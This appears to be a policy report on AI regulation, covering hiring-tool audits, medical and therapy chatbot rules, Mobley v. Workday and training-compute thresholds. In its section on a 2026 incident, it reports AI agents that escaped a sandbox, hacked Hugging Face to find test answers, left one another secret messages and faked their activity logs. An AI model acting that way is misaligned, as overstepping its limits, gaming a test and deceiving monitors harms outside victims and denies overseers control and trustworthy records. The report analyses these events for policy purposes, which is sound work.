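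The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in December 2023, under data protection law that restricts decisions made solely by machines. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks decided who got a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Colorado's original "substantial factor" test would also have covered the retailer, despite the software's 30% weight.

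### What 155 students could find

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to search for the documents that Local Law 144 requires, as a job applicant might. The researchers picked 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

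They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

That figure isn't a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them used a covered tool. Compliance was 100% if only the 14 that posted audits did, and about 10% if half of the 267 did. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, has no such tool, or has one but decided that the law doesn't cover it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

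The study has other limits. Cornell graduates mostly go into professional jobs, and shops or warehouses may use different tools. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The search took place four months after the law took effect, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. The replies turned up two audits that the students had missed, which suggests that an ordinary applicant might not find them easily either.

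The published audits probably overstate how fair the tools on the market are. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who carry out these audits said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an unfavorable audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. The companion study is based on interviews, so it can't show how large the overstatement is.

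Wright and colleagues would change what triggers the law. It could cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much the employer says it relies on the result. Employers would have little to interpret, and an agency could settle most disputes by looking at the product. But the law would also cover some tools that recruiters hardly use, and it might miss a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each candidate without giving a score.

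One employer told the researchers that it has stopped using automated tools for New York jobs but uses them elsewhere. Local Law 144 therefore changed how the company hires, though it's unclear whether its New York applicants are better off with human reviewers, whom nobody audits.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

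New York City relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144 and received very few. State auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's helpline, about automated hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them.

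The auditors also repeated the city's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The city had found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential problems, including with the independence of the bias auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. They counted problems, not companies, so this doesn't mean that more than half of the 32 broke the law. But both teams looked at the same companies, so the difference must come from how they checked.

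Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the names of the 32 companies from public audits, so all of them had already published something. The sample could not have included employers that quietly decided the law didn't cover them, and neither review provides any information about this group, which matters most.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak point because the city relied on complaints to find violations. It blamed that reliance on limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

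The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as well as more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing city laws. His early projects have mostly dealt with other issues, such as personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The City Council has ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

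### Chatbots that are not for medical use

In medicine, a product's stated purpose can take it outside the rules. Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require evidence that it is safe and works. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency decides whether software is a device by its intended use, not its underlying technology, and takes labels, instructions and marketing into account.

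A man who tells a general chatbot that his chest hurts and his left arm is numb may get the same answer that an app sold for detecting heart attacks would give him. The app is a medical device, but the chatbot probably isn't if its maker has consistently said that it is not for diagnosis. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in a thousand of them got a dangerously wrong answer, that would be more than 230,000 people a week.

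FDA rules allow the agency to infer a maker's intention from a product's design and how the maker distributes it, so a disclaimer won't protect a company whose adverts promise a diagnosis. But a company whose adverts are consistent with its disclaimer is in a strong position, whatever users ask the product.

The FDA revised its two main guidance documents on this subject on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA's commissioner presented them as promoting innovation in AI, though neither mentions AI. *Digital Health Policy*, from another law firm, Foley, nevertheless describes them as addressing AI chatbots. Both readings can be right, because a test based on purpose can apply to a technology without naming it.

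One document covers software that advises doctors, some of which Congress has excluded from the definition of a medical device if doctors can check the reasons for a recommendation themselves. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists transparency and human oversight among the decisive factors. In the new version, the FDA also eases enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The exclusion has the same weakness as New York's hiring law, because it depends on busy professionals using the opportunity to check.

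A chatbot for patients can't use that exclusion, because patients aren't health professionals. It has a better chance under the other document, which covers low-risk "general wellness" products that encourage healthy living. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises manufacturers to keep their claims, marketing and user experience strictly about wellness and to avoid features that could imply diagnosis. This is sensible advice for a wristband that shows only step counts, since it doesn't diagnose anything. A chatbot's maker can follow the same advice in its marketing, but half the conversations may still be about symptoms.

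The 2026 changes were modest. *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, argues that most of them tighten definitions and add examples. The difficulty with general-purpose chatbots predates the new guidance. It comes from the intended-use test, which works well when a product does one thing and its maker decides what that is.

### Illinois and AI therapy

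Some states avoid the question of intended use by regulating the service. An Illinois law adopted in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as keeping notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

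The Illinois law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve somebody's mental health. A disclaimer saying "I am not a therapist" should therefore do little to protect a company whose chatbot spends weeks treating a user's depression. An inspector can test whether a chatbot provides therapy by posing as a depressed user and reading the replies, without any access to the company.

The law, though, exempts self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. A company could call its chatbot a self-help resource and argue that the exemption applies, so the company's description of its product matters again. Nevada's 2025 law is easier to avoid. It covers AI systems specifically programmed to provide mental health care and claims that a system can provide it, so a general chatbot that is not advertised as providing such care is mostly outside the law.

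### When the customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, if they change its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it puts its own brand on one and no contract allocates the duties differently.

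The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system. It must still supply the necessary information and reasonable technical help, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

If a shop manager uses a chatbot to rank 400 CVs and the chatbot's terms clearly forbid this, Article 25 does not require the chatbot company to help the retailer. The maker of the underlying model must give some documentation to companies that build products on it, but this documentation describes the model in general, not how well it ranks applicants for shop jobs.

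A good argument for this arrangement is that the retailer chose the use, and the chatbot company had told its customers not to do it. A retailer that reads the rules will buy a tool built for ranking CVs from a provider that has done the compliance work, or have somebody read the CVs. Either option looks cheap compared with an estimated first-year compliance cost of over €200,000.

The rule will probably have little effect on retailers that haven't read it. Outsiders can't see what the manager pasted into the chatbot. The best evidence may be in the chatbot company's logs, but Article 25 doesn't require the company to look for it. The high-risk duties that a new provider would take on don't apply to hiring until December 2027, so authorities have no experience of enforcing the rule.

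### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 provides plenty of evidence for doubting that sector rules can work. The best reply is that applicants sometimes don't need an AI law. Discrimination law applies to decisions about jobs, so nobody has to prove that a tool is AI or that it "substantially assists" anyone.

Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the 1964 Civil Rights Act is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination. In 2023 the EEOC settled a case for $365,000 against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. The software applied a crude age limit, which many definitions of AI would not have covered.

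That case was against the employer, but in 2023 Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued a vendor, the personnel software company Workday. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that he alleged that its algorithm had discriminated against him. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems without success.

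Workday wasn't the employer in any of those cases, but federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on that basis. If employers had delegated rejecting and recommending candidates to the software, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be their agent. She distinguished this from software that only applies the employer's criteria. Local Law 144 puts duties only on employers, most of which rent their tools from vendors like Workday.

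In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age discrimination claim against Workday together, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026) because it is headquartered there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The ruling could affect other vendors, many of which are based in California.

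On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes that would also cover race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarised the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of the 15,000, and that each employer decides whether to switch the features on. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

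Workday's defence is that employers make the decisions. Employers in New York can similarly say that the software doesn't decide. Both may be right in some cases, but an applicant who gets an automatic rejection can't tell whether either claim is true. A law that covers only employers or only vendors gives the other group an excuse.

The lawsuit has produced facts that the Cornell students could not get. According to Workday, 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, so fewer than one in five had. If that is typical, many of the New York employers with no posted audit may have had nothing to audit. But the figure comes from a defendant and covers three features of a single company's product. Workday also says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert couldn't analyse age. That helps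 Workday in court, and it means nobody has yet used this data to find out whether older applicants did worse.

Lawsuits are a slow substitute for regulation. Mobley sued in 2023, and in 2027 the parties will still be arguing about who may take part in the case. Much of the law behind such cases rests on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. Private plaintiffs can still rely on it, so enforcement now depends more on cases like Mobley's.

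Illinois has written the doctrine into a rule on AI. Since January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The rule also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. It has no equivalent of New York's weighting test, so the retailer that gave its software a 30% weight would be liable if using the software's ratings had a discriminatory effect.

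From October 2027, Connecticut's law requires notices but no bias audits. It lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. That could create better incentives than New York's law, under which an employer gains little from publishing an audit and may give evidence to people who want to sue.

### What an enforcing authority needs

Enforcers most obviously need staff who can recognise a bad audit. The Comptroller's findings suggest that this is partly a matter of organisation. New York City already had technical experts in its Office of Technology and Innovation, and the agency had a written procedure for investigations, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies. The FDA, by contrast, employs engineers and doctors to review devices, but they never see a product whose maker has kept it outside the definition of a device.

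Investigators need records as well as expertise. Wright and colleagues thought in 2024 that the city had no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that Local Law 144 allows it to and that it rarely did. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. To check whether an employer gives a score more weight than anything else, an investigator needs the instructions to recruiters, and the scores and final decisions for all applicants, not just the successful ones. With those records, an investigator could calculate the 85% figure in the retailer's case in an afternoon. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

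Auditors also need access to the algorithm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules leave auditors to decide how to get that access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer who hires the auditor often can't help, because the vendor holds the model and its training data. Requiring vendors to open their systems to auditors would fix this, but a city has little power over a software company in another state.

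Each field also needs a regulator responsible for the harm itself. In New York, a consumer agency enforces the duty to publish bias audits but doesn't collect them centrally, while the EEOC, which can act on federal discrimination law, would usually learn of a biased tool only through a complaint. An employer could post a ratio of 0.70 on its website for a year without either agency having to act. Illinois avoided this problem with therapy by giving enforcement to the department that already licenses therapists, which knows what treatment looks like and has dealt with unlicensed practitioners. No such department exists for a chatbot that both ranks job applicants and discusses chest pains. The EEOC and the FDA could each examine one of those uses, but neither is responsible for the model behind both.

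## Training compute as a measure of capability

Capability-based rules impose duties on the developer of a powerful model, whether customers use it to rank job applicants or plan weddings. Lawmakers writing such rules need a way to tell which models are powerful, and nearly all have chosen training compute, because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable.

### Counting the operations

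A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the chips first run the text through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). They then work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is therefore roughly

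C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half of California's 10^26.

Chip-hours offer a check on this figure. Meta reported about 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At that speed, the chips would have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total. The formula's answer is about 34% of that, which is plausible because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A result of 3% or 130% would have meant one of the figures was wrong. An official who calculated compute from chip-hours alone, without allowing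 for the waiting, would have put Llama above California's threshold.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models accept either method, provided the estimate is within 30% of the true figure. If a model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, its developer could therefore follow the guidelines and still report 8.4 × 10^24, which is just below the EU threshold.

For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold.

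Developers continue training after this first stage. Fine-tuning, which adapts a model with a smaller set of examples, usually adds very little compute. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on ten billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the total for the first stage.

Reinforcement learning can add much more compute. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Each token takes about eight operations per parameter, two to write it and six to learn from the result. To take a model of Llama's size past 10^26 operations, a developer would have to do this with 19 trillion tokens, more than the model processed in its initial training. That was unlikely in 2024, but developers have since made reinforcement learning a large part of training, so a law that counted only the initial training would miss more compute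 every year.

### The thresholds

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the documentation duties that apply to all general-purpose models. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, its model doesn't pose such risks despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

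The Commission also uses compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Under its guidelines, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This combines a compute threshold with a test of output type, so a large weather model isn't general-purpose, however much compute its training used.

Companies that modify somebody else's model become providers if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly 500 times the compute needed to fine-tune it on ten billion tokens. Almost no business that adapts a large model will reach this threshold. The rule spares them a lot of paperwork, but a little fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's refusals, so someone can make a model much more dangerous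 without becoming its provider.

The federal government set a compute threshold before any state did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a biological model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the order's biological threshold but far below the general one.

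| Rule | Compute threshold | What else matters | Status in December 2026 | A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 | Must generate language, or images or video from text | Non-binding guideline | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models | In force | Covered |
| EU, modified model | Over a third of the original's compute | Applies to the company making the change | Non-binding guideline | Change must exceed 1.3 × 10^25 |
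| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Developer's revenue affects the duties | In force | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Developer's revenue | Applies from January 2027 | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Developer's revenue | Applies from January 2027 | Not covered |
| US order of 2023, general | Over 10^26 | None | Revoked | Not covered |
| US order of 2023, biological | Over 10^23 | Mainly biological sequence data | Revoked | Not covered |
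| California AB 1 | Over 10^25 | Other conditions in the bill | Proposed | Above the line |

### Why lawmakers use it

Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before training, so they can calculate training compute months before there is a model to test. The EU takes advantage of this by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. SB 53 covers developers as soon as they begin a training run that they intend to take past 10^26 operations.

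Most companies can also tell from their spending, without legal advice, that they fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. At Llama's efficiency, that much compute would take about 81 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most companies have spent nothing close to that on one model.

Outsiders have some ways to check how much compute a training run used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why regulators favour compute: large training runs need detectable buildings that use a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. Software that reads such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only when nobody was trying to disguise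 the work. Electricity use alone is a cruder signal, because a climate simulation also draws a lot of power for weeks.

The 2023 order used cloud companies in this way. It required reports on computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal connections. About 100,000 H100 chips provide that capacity, and they could perform 10^26 operations in about 34 days at the efficiency Meta achieved.

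*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report on which legislators based SB 53, concluded that compute is the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but that it is best combined with other measures.

### What the count leaves out

Better methods let developers train equally good models with less compute. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the standard tests it tried. V3 used less than a tenth of the compute and came out only five months later. A rule with a threshold of 10^25 operations would treat Llama 3.1 405B as a possible systemic risk but leave out V3.

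Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses after training. A user can have a model attempt a hard problem 1,000 times, reasoning at length each time, and keep the best answer. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^19 operations, or about 13 chip-hours. That is less than a millionth of the training compute, but the answer may be much better than the model's first try. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion paper, suggests that a capability which would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses a lot of compute on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the thresholds in Ansari's comparison, which covers the EU, the 2023 US order and British practice, accounts for compute used to produce answers.

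Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on text written by a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability. Suppose that a model of Llama's size writes one trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. The developer adds 14 trillion tokens of ordinary text and trains a model with 40 billion parameters on all of it, which takes 3.6 × 10^24. Even if the developer counts the compute used to write the synthetic text, the total is 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. That total excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model.

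Companies that want to avoid a threshold can make use of all these gaps, by building on an earlier model or by spending less in training and more in use. Lawmakers have anticipated some of this:

- SB 53 adds the compute a developer spends on later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the compute of the original run, so splitting the work into stages doesn't help.
- The Commission's guidelines also count compute spent on generating private synthetic data for training.
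- The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.
- The Commission's power to designate smaller models is a backstop for cases that no clause foresaw.

The New York clause handles distillation best because it depends on where a model's ability came from. It is also hard to enforce, since a regulator would need the developer's training records to establish that. No law on the list has a clause for the compute a model uses when it runs.

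All the thresholds rely on developers' own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of checking them. Chips could keep a tamper-proof count of their own operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that this technology would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, an authority that doubts a figure has to ask for the records.

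A threshold can also cover too much. In comments on a draft of the 2025 California report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out that people may come to regard some very large models as manageable, while smaller ones come to deserve attention. It expected thresholds to become too broad or too narrow by default, perhaps both at once, and said the policy would need updating either way. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, but no formula determines when or by how much.

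### The attack on Hugging Face

In summer 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It ran AI agents on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and on a more capable unreleased one, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It kept the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. Although nobody had told them to attack another company, they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

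The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with the test. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible.

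SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents had been in force since January. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the Assembly's hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was referring to the seriousness of the incident, not the models' training compute.

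*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Such an incident can be unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or bodily injury, a loss of control that does the same, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The attack by OpenAI's agents injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so none of these applied. The definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but not on the required scale.

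The remaining kind of incident requires no injury or damage. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone or had simply used every available means to finish the task. Late in August, after Snow had spoken, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local's summary, agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The secret messages and faked logs look like deception to subvert monitoring in any ordinary sense.

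The evaluation exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, so it is narrower than some press reports suggested. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met, and the later findings don't change that.

The state's position therefore depends mostly on the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest condition to meet, since almost any gain in ability slightly raises the potential for harm, and this attack was far from causing mass injury. Their reading is reasonable, but so is the opposite one. Many people would raise their estimate of the risk if hundreds of agents cooperated to attack an outside company and hide the evidence, and an official could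 have said so. After the investigation appeared, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The compute threshold was not the obstacle here. SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, had the same threshold but defined an incident more broadly. Its definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes it would have covered the attack, though OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk.

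New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would not have done better than California's SB 53. Arnold and Llerena note that both define critical safety incidents in the same words as SB 53, and neither applies until 2027. The reporting deadlines differ, but a deadline only matters if the event is reportable. New York allows 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS.

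A report under SB 53 would also have contained little more than the date, a brief summary and the reasons the event qualified, and OpenAI voluntarily published far more. The law's narrow definition of a reportable event matters more for attacks whose victims don't notice. Anthropic found three cases in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems, but only when it reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's announcement. SB 53 didn't require it to report those either. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other such cases there have been.

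SB 53 also gives the state some information on unreleased models by requiring summaries of internal risk from the largest developers. The summaries cover any assessments the developer has made and are due every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to do fewer risk assessments if a duty applies only when it does one and the law sets no minimum. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

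OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But in November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company for making AI agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to Bonk (2026) in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

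### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December Anthropic gave lawmakers another reason to worry about SB 53, this time about its compute threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. An Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

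Frontier developers had been increasing training compute so fast that 10^26 operations looked modest. According to a figure Ansari cites, training compute had doubled about every six months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates. Six doublings in three years would have multiplied that by 64, so the leading models of spring 2026 would have been expected to take more than 10^27 operations. According to Kaplan's article, most of Anthropic's models took less than a tenth of that.

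Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because a developer qualifies by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations. A commenter on backslashN's post argued that the disclosure is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having passed that threshold, though this is a guess. But many of the law's duties apply model by model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and an event counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves a frontier model. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations broke out of a test and caused a disaster, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report it as a critical safety incident.

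The disclosure is consistent with compute being important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which includes the many experiments behind each finished model. A threshold counts only the compute used to train the model itself, so a company can use an enormous amount to find better methods and then apply them in a fairly small training run.

Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check training compute figures. People who follow AI companies closely had overestimated Anthropic's compute and had no way of finding out until the company told them. backslashN was more pessimistic. Some proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring the large clusters that frontier training needs, and backslashN argued that if developers can train such models with less compute, smaller clusters that nobody monitors will become a problem sooner.

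### California's review and AB 1

California was already reconsidering its law. On 18 November the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a review for which Governor Newsom had convened a group of experts. The announcement of the review, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The review recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and use, and developers would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

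These proposals revive some provisions that legislators had given up. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. Newsom leaves office in January, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature to carry out the recommendations.

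AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. It would also rewrite SB 53, place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI who went through the text in *RTFB*, strongly supports the bill and expects legislators to fix some technical problems in it. The Attorney General is a co-sponsor of AB 1 and of SB 27, a more aggressive companion bill.

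The lower threshold would match California's rule to the EU's and address part of the problem that Anthropic revealed. It would cover a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and a new model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but not a model like DeepSeek-V3, which used 3.3 × 10^24. Lowering the threshold also wouldn't have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, because that depended on the definition of an incident, which AB 1 would have to change separately.

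### What a lower line costs

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26 (90% confidence for each range). At the midpoints of these ranges, about 205 and 97, the lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models as the higher one.

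If testing a model and writing its safety report costs $500,000, the extra 108 models would cost their developers $54 million in total by the end of 2028. A model just above 10^25 operations needs about $16 million of computing at $2 per chip-hour, so testing and reporting would add about 3%. For a model just above 10^26, they would add 0.3%. These costs look bearable, and Mowshowitz says AB 1's meaningful restrictions would fall only on frontier companies. But outside evaluators would cost more than a report, and the state would need enough specialists to read twice as many reports.

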